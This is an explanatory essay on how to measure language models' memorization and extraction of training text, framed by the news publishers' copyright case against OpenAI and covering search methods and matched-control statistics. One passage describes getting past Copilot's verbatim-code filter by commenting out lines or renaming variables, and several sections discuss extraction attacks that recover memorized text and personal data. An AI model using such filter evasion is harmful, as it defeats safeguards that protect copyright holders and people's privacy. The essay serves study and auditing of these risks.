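Extraction attacks do not reflect a model's average behaviour. Haviv and colleagues cite this warning from Nicholas Carlini, a researcher behind several of the best-known attacks. Average behaviour may be what matters for fair use. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that transformativeness "is measured by outputs under realistic conditions". Sag, a copyright scholar at Emory University, filed the brief in the OpenAI litigation in support of neither side. He starts from the principle that copying doesn't replace a work if it never communicates the author's expression to a new audience. If that is right, the text ChatGPT shows its users should matter much more than text an expert can force out of it.

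One of the precedents Sag relies on, *Authors Guild v. Google*, complicates this. The court also considered determined users, since it took great effort to assemble even 16% of a book from Google's snippets. Some of ChatGPT's users are determined too. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the news publishers' brief lists third-party tools on OpenAI's platform with names such as Bypass Paywall and Remove Paywall. Realistic conditions should probably include people who try to get articles for free, in roughly their actual proportion.

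The best-known figure for ordinary use comes from OpenAI, one of the defendants. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September, the company reports that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of "verbatim regurgitation". According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts found between 0.02 and 1.1 instances per million conversations, depending on whose articles they looked for.

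OpenAI doesn't give a minimum match length for its count of 24, and refers to a separate statement of facts for support. The longest matches it mentions had 29 and 43 words, or roughly 39 and 57 tokens. Researchers usually require 50 tokens before they call a match extraction, so by that estimate only the longer one would qualify. The count also leaves out close paraphrases, which are part of the publishers' complaint.

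The rate is easy to work out:

24 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.0000012, or 1.2 per million conversations

Someone who had ten conversations a day would expect to see one of these matches about every 228 years. At the same rate, a service handling a hypothetical billion conversations a day would produce about 1,200 matches a day, or 438,000 a year. The rate per conversation is better evidence of what people use ChatGPT for, while the total is more relevant to harm. Even so, the total may not mean much harm if most matches are a sentence or two long, since matches that short would lead hardly anyone to cancel a newspaper subscription.

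The choice of denominator also matters, because most people who use ChatGPT aren't asking about the news. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' earlier estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of the sampled conversations, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million, would contain relevant material. If all 24 matches were among them, 2% to 12% of the relevant conversations contained copied text, compared with 0.00012% of the whole sample. This is a rough calculation based on an estimate the publishers made before they had the logs.

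OpenAI also describes tests in which experts wrote the prompts. All the results below, including those of the publishers' experts, are as OpenAI reports them.

| What was tested | Who tested it | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' conversations | OpenAI's expert | 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim matches |
| Prompts about the articles | OpenAI's expert | 710 articles, more than 68,000 outputs | No regurgitation |
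| Prompts designed to extract text | OpenAI's expert | 19 articles, more than 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Forced extraction, partly from non-public models | Publishers' experts | More than 250 million prompts | Some text from under 2.6% of the articles; on average, under 4.4% of the text of each of those |

OpenAI compares the last of these figures, an average of 4.4%, with the 16% in *Authors Guild*. The comparison helps its case, but that average could include some articles that came out almost whole. The *Times* alone is suing over about six million articles, so if even 2% of them came out almost whole, that would be 120,000.

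The publishers mainly respond that the sample of conversations is unreliable. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued, and had replaced about a tenth of those the publishers selected for the sample. They asked the judge to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose, and to find that complete logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" regurgitation.

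Copying would probably have been rare in the sample even without the replacements. If it was ten times as frequent in the two million missing conversations as in the rest, the original sample would have contained about 46 matches instead of 24, which is still only 2.3 per million. The deletions could matter more because they removed conversations from the pool that was sampled, including those that users had deleted or had told ChatGPT not to keep. People who use a chatbot to get around a paywall might be more likely than others to do that, though it would be hard to check now.

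The publishers also allege that the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. Such a shortage would have little effect on an estimate of how often ChatGPT repeats memorized articles, but it could badly distort an assessment of a complaint such as Like Company's. Even a perfect sample would be weak evidence of what the model's weights contain, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for copies of old articles.

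The dispute over the sample has also delayed part of the case. PPC Land reports that the publishers sought judgment on ChatGPT's outputs only against Microsoft, because they thought it was too early to seek it against OpenAI before the court ruled on sanctions. OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 in a brief of 23 October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

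## Finding the source of an output by near-duplicate search

OpenAI's expert searched conversations for articles that the publishers had already named. An evaluator who starts from a suspicious output has a harder job, because any of several billion documents might be the source. Evaluators usually normalize the text, search for exact shared runs of words and then for near-duplicates, and read the matches. Most of the tools come from deduplication, the removal of repeated text from a dataset before training.

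### Searching for exact runs

Normalizing means removing differences that don't matter, such as capital letters, doubled spaces and line breaks. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a news dataset in which two copies of a sentence differ only in a comma after "1979". A simple string comparison would count them as different sentences. The evaluator has to normalize the output and the training data in the same way, which is harder when somebody else built the index. If the index preserves capitals, lowercasing the output will lose matches.

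Reading trillions of words for every query would take too long, so search tools sort the text in advance. A suffix array lists every position in a text, ordered alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "banana", the endings in order are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. They start at letters 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3, and those six numbers are the array. All the places where "an" occurs are next to each other in the list, so a computer can find them by repeatedly halving the list, much as people look up a word in a dictionary. Doubling the size of the corpus adds only about one more step to the search.

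*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) built suffix arrays for 5 trillion tokens of open training data. It can count how often a phrase occurs in a 1.4-trillion-token dataset in less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index is 3.5 times the size of the data. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text and used it to search 46 terabytes, but its longest queries took up to 25 seconds.

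With these tools the evaluator still has to decide which phrases to look up. OLMoTrace does this automatically for OLMo, a family of language models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find every run of tokens in the answer that also appears in the training data and isn't part of a longer matching run.
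2. Keep the runs that combine length with rare words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each run.
4. Merge overlapping runs, and merge snippets from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the whole conversation.

The main part of this search covers 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens. OLMoTrace is good for exploring but less good for measuring, because it discards most matches in the second step and its runs can't continue past the end of a sentence. A copied page would therefore show up as a series of sentence-length matches. To find the longest shared run, an evaluator should query infini-gram directly.

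### Jaccard similarity and MinHash

Exact search is easy to defeat. Changing every tenth word of a 100-word passage from a novel, starting with the fifth, leaves no unchanged run longer than nine words. Most readers would still recognize the passage, but researchers usually require a run of about 37 words before they count a match as extraction.

A more tolerant method is to break each text into overlapping n-grams, which are runs of n words, and compare the two sets. Jaccard similarity is the number of n-grams that both texts contain, divided by the number that at least one of them contains:

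J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

The 100-word passage has 96 five-word runs. Changing one word in the middle removes five and creates five new ones, so J is 91 ÷ 101, or 0.90. Changing ten words in the pattern above replaces 50 runs, and J falls to 46 ÷ 146, or 0.32. With shorter n-grams, word changes would lower J less, but more matches would occur by chance.

Jaccard similarity also depends on length. An exact 100-word quotation from a 100,000-word novel has a similarity of about 0.001 with the whole book, so the evaluator should cut long sources into windows about as long as the output. The evaluator can also measure what share of the output appears anywhere in the corpus. Xu and colleagues did this to find test questions that had leaked into web data, and labeled a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its 50-character strings appeared there. But a text assembled from many sources could also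 get a high score.

Calculating J for an output and every document in a large corpus would be very slow, so MinHash estimates it from short summaries. A hash function assigns each n-gram a number that looks random but is always the same for that n-gram, and MinHash keeps only the smallest number for each document. Two documents have the same smallest number if the n-gram that produced it is in both. *Finding Similar Items II* (Schönhuth, 2023) explains that the probability of this is J. With a hundred different hash functions, the share for which the two documents' smallest numbers match is a good estimate of J.

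Even comparing summaries takes too long for billions of documents, so the computer divides each summary into b bands of r numbers. It considers a pair only if all the numbers match in at least one band. A given band matches with probability J^r and fails to match with probability 1 − J^r. The probability that all b bands fail is (1 − J^r)^b, so

P(pair caught) = 1 − (1 − J^r)^b

| Jaccard similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 15 bands of 5 | 450 bands of 20 |
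|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 70% | 1.6% |
| 0.4 | 19% | 14% | 0.0005% |

Castillo's *Locality-Sensitive Hashing (LSH)* illustrates the trade-off by reducing the number of bands from 20 to 15, which lets fewer dissimilar pairs through but misses more similar ones. Lee and colleagues used the settings in the last column (their formula swaps the letters b and r). These settings separate similar from dissimilar pairs much more sharply, but require 9,000 numbers per document instead of 100.

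Strict settings make sense for deduplication, where a false match can delete a useful document. Looser settings are better when searching for a source, because a false match only adds a little checking. But even the loosest settings in the table would catch the passage with every tenth word changed only about 6% of the time.

### Edit distance and embeddings

Edit distance handles that passage much better. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Lee and colleagues convert it into a similarity score:

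edit similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

The altered passage needs ten word substitutions in 100 words to match the original, so its edit similarity is 0.9. This is much closer to a reader's impression than its Jaccard similarity of 0.32. Because edit distance is slow to compute, evaluators use it only on candidates that a faster search has found.

*Retracing the Past* (2025) combines the two kinds of search. Infini-gram retrieves documents that share some phrases with the output. An alignment program then extends the longest shared run in both directions, looking for a 50-token stretch with at most 0, 5 or 10 mismatches. If each word is one token, allowing five mismatches would catch the altered passage. The nine-word runs are too short to be good evidence, but they can still help find the source.

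The search itself can also allow for word substitutions. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds while allowing words to be inserted, deleted or replaced by words with related meanings. Its standard for related meanings is loose, however, with "gold medal" and "bronze medals" given a similarity of about 0.62.

A thorough paraphrase may share few phrases with its source, and an image has no words to match. For these, evaluators can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar items get similar lists. Evaluators usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Shifting a photograph slightly to the left changes almost every pixel but should barely affect its embedding.

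Two photographs of the Eiffel Tower at sunset may have similar embeddings even if neither photographer copied the other. Such false matches become a bigger problem as the collection grows. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) computed embeddings for 192 million web documents and measured how close each one was to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. In the largest samples, the neighbours were much closer than the trend in smaller samples predicted. A similarity threshold that works well on a million documents may therefore produce far too many false matches on a billion.

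### What deduplication revealed about memorization

Lee and colleagues originally used these methods to clean training data. In C4, a collection of 360 million web documents, they found a 61-word piece of spam about wedding decorations that occurred 61,036 times. They trained three models: one on the original data, one on data with near-duplicate documents removed, and one on data with repeated runs of at least 50 tokens removed. Each model then generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. In the first model's output, 1.9% of tokens belonged to a 50-token run copied from the training data, compared with 0.19% for the second and 0.14% for the third.

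According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), if a sequence appears ten times in the training data, models generate it about a thousand times as often as one that appears once. The number of copies a search finds is therefore worth reporting along with the best match.

Counting only exact copies of a passage understates how much the training data repeats it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, trained four small models on 100-token test sequences and altered copies of them, and worked out how many exact copies would have produced the same amount of memorization. A copy with ten tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model, and a copy with half its tokens replaced still had some effect. So the passage with every tenth word changed, which MinHash would usually miss, could contribute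 a lot to what a model memorizes.

Training data can contain many near-duplicates of a passage, even after deduplication. Shilov and colleagues searched part of SlimPajama, a training dataset whose makers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They estimated that passages with about 1,000 exact copies each had another 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 edits. Some came from Wikipedia articles about French communes, which follow one template with the names and a few details changed. Removing exact 50-token repeats would still leave thousands of near-duplicates per passage.

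Paraphrases mattered less in their experiments, especially those that kept less of the original wording. This may not be true of larger models. Kazdan and colleagues found that as models become more capable, training on a text and training on its translation change the weights in increasingly similar ways. But they did not test whether a model that had seen only the translation could recite the original.

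It's harder to say where an output came from when the same text appears in many places. A line from *Harry Potter* might have reached a model through the book, reviews and thousands of fan pages. A search can list all of these, but it can't measure how much each one contributed.

### False matches and missed copies

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) runs OLMoTrace's method on a model's short biography of Celine Dion. The matches include "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988". Any two biographies of Dion are likely to share phrases like these. OLMoTrace's filter for rare words doesn't help much because it scores each word separately, so "Eurovision Song Contest" scores as rare even though the three words nearly always occur together.

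Quotations and shared older sources are harder to recognize. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and OLMoTrace matched "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. But Bilbo shouts this line in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so the fan was probably quoting too. An evaluator who stopped at the first match would have named the wrong source. It helps to check the dates of the matching documents and search for earlier versions outside the training data.

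Light rewording can make a search miss copied text. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, tested an option in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. When they typed the start of a famous function from the video game *Quake*, the filter stopped Copilot from completing it. When they put a comment sign before each line, Copilot printed the whole function with comment signs. Translating the variable names into French also got past the filter.

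Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that stopped a model from completing any run of ten tokens that occurred at least ten times in its training data. Some outputs were still close copies, because the filter had changed only about one token in ten. In *Bartz*, it mattered that Anthropic's software caught infringing text before users saw it. Their results suggest that a court should ask whether such software also catches near-copies.

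OLMoTrace has the same weakness with code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace worked well on seven-token snippets, even after the researchers renamed variables. Longer snippets contained more renamed variables, which left only short runs of unchanged code. Many programs share those runs, so OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first.

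The developers of most commercial models keep their training data secret, so outside evaluators can't search it. They can search a public web crawl instead, but finding no match there is only weak evidence that the output wasn't copied, because the model may have trained on licensed articles or scanned books. A match can also mislead if the page is newer than the model, since somebody may have posted the model's own output. A copyright owner with a particular work in mind can compare the output with that work directly.

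### What a match proves

Even a long match in the right training data shows only that two texts resemble each other. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of an output. In another of their examples, OLMo solved a competition problem, and one line of its working also appears in the training data. As with 2^100, the model may have done the arithmetic. Showing memorization requires comparing the output with matched controls. Near-duplicate search helps in choosing these controls. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as unseen only if nothing in the training data is within a chosen distance of it.

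A match also doesn't show that a court would consider the output copying. Haviv and colleagues describe how courts filter out facts, ideas and stock elements before they compare what is left. If the sixty words an answer shares with a news article are the date of a trial, the charges and a quotation from the judge, filtering may leave almost nothing that belongs to the newspaper. A search tool would score the match just as highly if all sixty words were the reporter's own description of the courtroom.

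## Testing whether a model memorized a passage

A search can find the likely source of an output, but it can't show that the model stored the passage. To test for that, researchers usually take a 100-token passage from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens as a prompt and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. They use greedy decoding, so each passage needs only one attempt and either passes or fails. According to Cooper and colleagues, this is the standard measure in research and in AI companies' reports on new models.

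The test takes little compute, but it misses a lot of memorized text. It doesn't count a passage as memorized if the model gets 49 of the 50 tokens right, or if some other wording is very slightly more probable than the original. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. The greedy continuation from Llama 1 13B differs a little from Fitzgerald's text, so the passage fails the test. But that continuation has a probability of 0.1477, and the exact text 0.1431. A user who sampled from the model would get Fitzgerald's exact words about one time in seven.

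### Probabilistic extraction

Probabilistic extraction replaces the pass-or-fail result with p, the probability that the model outputs the whole passage after the prompt. This is the product of the passage's token probabilities. Researchers often assume top-40 sampling, in which the decoder keeps the 40 most probable tokens at each step, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and draws one. If any token of the passage falls outside the top 40, p is zero.

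One attempt misses the passage with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. So

P(passage appears at least once in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For the *Gatsby* passage, ten tries give a 79% chance of seeing the exact text at least once. If p, the chance of seeing the exact text on a single try, is 0.001, a thousand tries give a 63% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 tries. When p is small, reaching 95% takes about 3 ÷ p tries.

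To tell whether a match reflects memorization or luck, researchers need to know how probable the passage would be if the model had never seen it. The formula implies that any passage with p above zero will turn up eventually, so a match alone may be luck.

### Why a match needs a control

Cooper and colleagues showed that a match can be misleading without a control. They used the "Repeat after me" prompt to ask the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and 3,000 entries too new to be in it. The model repeated 70.1% of the old openings exactly and 70.6% of the new ones. Someone who tested only the old entries could have mistakenly reported a 70% extraction rate.

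More sophisticated tests can have the same problem. In 2024 Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorized if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues ran a slightly modified version of this test on Llama 2 13B. They found a 14-token prompt for Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", and a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. The prompt for Brunson's remark contained several of his words. Llama may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but finding a shorter prompt doesn't prove it.

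### The matched comparison, step by step

Their solution is to run the same test on texts that the model can't have seen:

1. Choose the passages to test and a set of matched controls, usually from texts written after training ended.
2. Fix the model, the prompts, the decoding method and the scoring rule. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, which here is the share of unseen passages that the test would wrongly call memorized.
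3. Score the passages and the controls in exactly the same way, for example by p.
4. Rank the controls' scores and use one of the highest as the threshold.
5. Claim memorization only for passages that score above the threshold.

The chosen false-positive rate determines which control sets the threshold. For each passage, the researcher computes a conformal p-value (which is different from the probability p):

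p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) ÷ (number of controls + 1)

Suppose a researcher uses 99 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 5%. If two controls score at least as high as the passage, the p-value is 3 ÷ 100, or 0.03, and the researcher can claim memorization. If seven do, the p-value is 0.08 and the researcher can't. The passage must score above the fifth-highest control, because then at most four controls score at least as high and the p-value is 0.05 or less.

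This works because, if the controls are well matched, an unseen passage is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five. This is true whatever the distribution of the scores. The test also needs no special rule for the instruction "Repeat after me", because it raises the controls' scores just as much.

With 99 controls, the false-positive rate can't be set below 1%, because even a passage that ranks above every control gets a p-value of 1/100. A rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 controls. The rate is also an average over possible sets of controls. Cooper and colleagues calculate that with 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate for 95% of such sets would be between 0.03% and 0.2%.

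The guarantee applies to one passage at a time. Someone who tests 1,000 unseen passages at a 5% false-positive rate should expect about 50 false claims. The simplest correction is a stricter rate for each passage, but with 5,000 controls this can keep the chance of any false claim to 5% for at most 250 passages. An audit of a novelist's whole catalogue would soon exceed that limit.

### The Wikipedia experiment

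OLMo's training data is public, so Cooper and colleagues could check which texts the model had seen. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. They prompted OLMo 2 32B with 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its greedy continuation matched the next 10 or the next 50 tokens.

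| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

The false-positive floor is the rate at which the same test flags unseen passages. At 10 tokens, about a quarter of the apparent extraction is therefore no more than ordinary prediction would produce, although the comparison can't show which quarter. At 50 tokens the floor comes from a single matching control, and that one turned out to contain older text, so the real share of noise is probably below 5%. For a continuation of just one token, the model matched 65% of the training passages and 58% of the unseen ones. (Researchers still dispute whether runs as short as five words can count as extraction.)

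Fewer of the long passages match, but those matches are better evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues also scored passages by probability instead of greedy decoding, with thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A 10-token passage had to score above 0.95 to count as memorized, while a 50-token passage had to score above only 0.0000089, because unseen passages of that length hardly ever scored higher. After subtracting the false-positive rate, they counted 1.06% of the 10-token passages and 2.64% of the 50-token passages as memorized. Greedy decoding had found only 0.74% of the 50-token passages, even before any subtraction.

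The comparison also helps when models differ in size, because larger models predict all text better, so a higher match rate doesn't by itself show that they memorize more. Cooper and colleagues set a separate threshold for each size of OLMo 2, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The share of 50-token passages that counted as memorized still rose, from 7.62% for the 7-billion-weight model to 11.38% for the 32-billion-weight model.

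Even new Wikipedia entries can reuse old text, and 12 of the 5,000 controls did. At the strictest setting, where a passage has to beat every control, removing those 12 raised the measured memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. Bad controls of this kind make the test miss memorization, but they don't produce false positives.

Near-duplicates also matter in the dispute over whether extraction is reliable evidence of memorization. Morris and colleagues, and separately Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues, have argued that it isn't, because models can complete text they were not trained on. Cooper and colleagues reply that neither group removed near-duplicates of the training data from the text it treated as unseen, and that some of this text was famous, such as quotations from the US Constitution. That seems a good answer for the Constitution, but it doesn't explain how a model could calculate 2^100.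 Matched controls can also handle arithmetic if they are other calculations of similar difficulty.

### Testing a whole book

Cooper and colleagues test single works with what they call a census, because an average over Wikipedia is little help in judging one novel. They score every overlapping 50-token passage in the book, using the preceding 50 tokens as the prompt. The control is a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training data ends. Its highest passage score, rounded up to the next power of ten, is the threshold. The result is the share of the older book's text in passages scoring above the threshold.

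They tested four books that were in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B:

| Book in the training data | Newer book used as the control | Threshold | Share memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Brown, *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10^-21 | 68.5% |
| Suzanne Collins, *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10^-27 | 53.3% |
| Ta-Nehisi Coates, *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10^-24 | 31.3% |
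| Joseph Finder, *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10^-24 | Almost none |

These thresholds are small because a passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A passage of 50 tokens with a probability of 38% each has a total probability of about 10^-21. No passage of Brown's own new prose in *The Secret of Secrets* exceeded that, but more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* did. Most of that text was well above the threshold, since raising the threshold by a factor of 100,000 still left 55.6% of the book above it. Only one passage of *Killer Instinct* passed, so the test doesn't flag a book merely because the model trained on it.

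The control books first had to be cleared of quotations from earlier works. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and also quotes *The Hunger Games*. One famous line can push the threshold close to 1 and hide nearly all the memorization in the older book. Cooper and colleagues therefore went through the highest-scoring control passages, used Anthropic's Claude to search the web for earlier sources, and had a person verify each one before removing the passage. This is reasonable, but removing a passage can never raise the threshold, so it can never reduce the amount of memorization found. An expert who relied on a census in court should be ready to produce the list of removed passages and their sources.

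They did not remove quotations from the older books, so some of the 31.3% of Coates's book may be other people's words, which the model could have learned elsewhere and Coates may not own. A census also has no false-positive rate. It compares one book with one other book, and the overlapping passages aren't independent samples.

### Memorized but not extractable

If a model has a 10^-21 probability of producing a passage on each attempt, it would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts to have a 95% chance of producing it. At a thousand attempts a second, those attempts would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Calling such a passage extractable would be odd, even if the comparison with unseen text shows that the model memorized it.

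Cooper and colleagues therefore propose two conditions for "extractable memorization". The passage must score above the threshold from the matched comparison, and the model must be able to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. As an example, they require a 95% chance of producing the passage within 100,000 attempts, which means a probability of at least 0.00003 per attempt. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets this standard word for word. The model has memorized another 56.2% of the book, but nobody could expect to extract that text by sampling.

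The typewriter argument fails for the extractable passages. Each is more than 10^16 times as probable as the threshold set using Brown's unseen prose, a difference far too large to be due to luck.

The relevant percentage depends on the legal question. If a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized, as Cooper and Grimmelmann argue, the figure to use is 68.5%. If courts ask whether a work is straightforward to extract, as Lemley and Cooper expect, even 12.3% may be too high, since few people would call 100,000 attempts at a 50-token passage straightforward. Cooper treats market substitution as a separate question from both memorization and extraction, and fragments obtained this way seem unlikely to replace many sales.

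Text can also be extracted with beam search, which follows several of the most probable continuations at once instead of drawing one at random. Cooper and colleagues used it to recover 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, using about as much compute as 20 samples per passage. But the search returned up to 800 candidates for each passage, and someone without the book might not know which was right. The top candidates alone covered 6.1% of the book. A claim that a text is or isn't extractable should therefore specify the decoding method and the number of attempts.

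### Counting near-verbatim copies

So far a single changed comma has been enough to make a copy fail. Near-verbatim scoring allows for small differences by adding up the probabilities of all continuations within a chosen edit distance of the original, often five tokens out of 50. For the *Gatsby* passage, the exact text and two close variants already give

0.1477 + 0.1431 + 0.0671 = 0.3579

so the chance of getting a near-copy is at least 36%, compared with 14% for the exact words.

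A passage has too many variants to score them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from a 50-token passage in at most two places. Sampling avoids scoring every variant, but it takes around 100,000 samples per passage to measure a probability of 0.1% reliably.

In their work on near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues use a form of beam search instead. At each step, the search keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations and extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens. After 50 steps it has up to 800 complete continuations, and it adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the original. The true probability of a near-verbatim continuation can't be lower than this sum, because the search can miss close variants but can't overcount them.

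In a test of OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, a passage counted as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%. Switching from exact to near-verbatim scoring raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. In some experiments, the switch raised a passage's score from zero to more than 0.85, because a single token outside the model's top 40 reduces the exact score to zero even if the model gets every other token right.

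For *The Da Vinci Code*, near-verbatim scoring raises the extractable share from 12.3% to 18.7%. This method is less useful for finding all the memorized text, because at very low probabilities the beam search misses so many variants that it finds only 51.5% of the book, compared with 68.5% for exact scoring.

Near-verbatim scores need their own threshold, because allowing edits also makes unseen passages easier to match. For *The Hunger Games*, the threshold rises from 10^-27 to 10^-26. Researchers keep the permitted edit distance small because a measure loose enough to recognize paraphrases would also count text the model could have produced by generalizing.

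### Poor controls and negative results

Good controls don't always exist. The Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in the training data of most language models, and there will be no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls. A researcher could use other detective stories that the model hasn't seen, but this supports only the weaker claim that the passage is more predictable than unseen detective fiction in general. If Conan Doyle's prose is unusually easy to predict, the threshold will be too low and the actual false-positive rate will be higher than stated. As a precaution, researchers can calibrate against several books and use the highest threshold, as Cooper and colleagues did when they applied Brown's threshold of 10^-21 to all the books.

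Negative results remain inconclusive even with good controls, because the test limits false positives but not how much memorization it misses. Lemley and Cooper point out that newer methods keep finding material that older ones missed, so Llama may still have memorized parts of *Killer Instinct*. Chatbots are especially likely to produce misleading negatives. Cooper notes that the standard test doesn't tend to extract training data from them, although researchers have extracted books from some commercial models by other means. If a service doesn't reveal token probabilities, outsiders have to estimate p by sampling, and no feasible number of samples could measure a probability near 10^-21.

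### Matched controls and independent creation

Copyright law has a similar problem with human authors, because two people can create the same work independently. Wisconsin Law Journal (2001) reports an appeals court decision about a sculpture of a drummer boy. The jury had found that the defendant had access to the plaintiff's earlier sculpture and that the two sculptures were substantially similar. It still had to decide whether the later sculpture was copied, because "copying is the opposite of independent creation".

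When evidence of access is weak, a plaintiff can try to prove copying through an expert who testifies that the similarities are "striking". *Selle v. Gibb and the Forensic Analysis of Plagiarism* explains that the law reserves this word for similarities that only copying can explain, not coincidence, independent creation or a common source. In *Selle v. Gibb* (1984), the case in the title, a composer persuaded a jury that the Bee Gees had copied his song. The trial judge set the verdict aside, and the Seventh Circuit agreed. Nobody had refuted the band's testimony that they wrote their song independently.

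A music expert has to judge by ear how likely a similarity is to arise without copying. A matched comparison measures this by counting how often material that the model never saw scores as high as the passage. It also presumes that there was no copying until the evidence shows otherwise. The copyright lawyer William Patry (2005) argues that the plaintiff always has to persuade the court that copying took place, and criticizes some federal appeals judges in New York for getting this wrong. One opinion from that court, on FindLaw, calls independent creation an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove. In the matched comparison, the developer doesn't have to prove anything, because a passage counts as memorized only if it scores higher than the controls.

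Even a test with a 1% false-positive rate can be wrong about most of the passages it flags. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 passages, and the model has memorized 100 of them and never seen the other 9,900. If the test catches half of the memorized passages and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag 50 memorized passages and 99 unseen ones, so only about a third of the flagged passages will be memorized. A civil court asks whether copying is more likely than not, so it would need other evidence too, such as proof that the work was in the training data. The strict thresholds that researchers prefer can also miss passages that the evidence as a whole would show the model had memorized.

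The test also doesn't show where the model learned a passage. If a novelist and a model both took a line from Poe, the novelist has no claim to it. If the model learned the novelist's own line from a fan page, it has still copied her words indirectly. Both cases might produce the same score, so somebody has to trace the line's history.

Buccafusco argues in the *William & Mary Law Review* that copyright law should abandon independent creation and look only at how similar two works are. If courts did that, it would matter much less for infringement whether a model had memorized a passage or arrived at it some other way.

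Under current law, the comparison with independent creation is weakest for copying that doesn't repeat the original's wording. Llama borrowed the name and history of the hero of *Sandman Slim*. A human novelist who had read the book and did the same could hardly claim independent creation, but a test for 50 matching tokens would miss this kind of copying.

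## What extraction studies have found, and how to read their numbers

Published figures for how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* a model can reproduce include 96.3%, 76.8% and 43.3%. The 96.3% and 43.3% figures are both for Llama 3.1 70B and differ only in how probable a passage had to be for the researchers to count it. The 76.8% figure comes from a different model and a different kind of test. All three figures are correct, but quoting one without explaining the method can badly mislead people.

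### Early results

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that large language models memorize more than many researchers then assumed. Those researchers expected very little memorization because the models predicted new text almost as well as the text they had trained on. Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and looked for text to which the model gave a suspiciously high probability. One test compared GPT-2 with an ordinary file-compression program, which also handles repetitive text well but has memorized nothing. They inspected 1,800 of the most suspicious samples and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed 604 distinct memorized passages, including one with a person's name, address and phone number.

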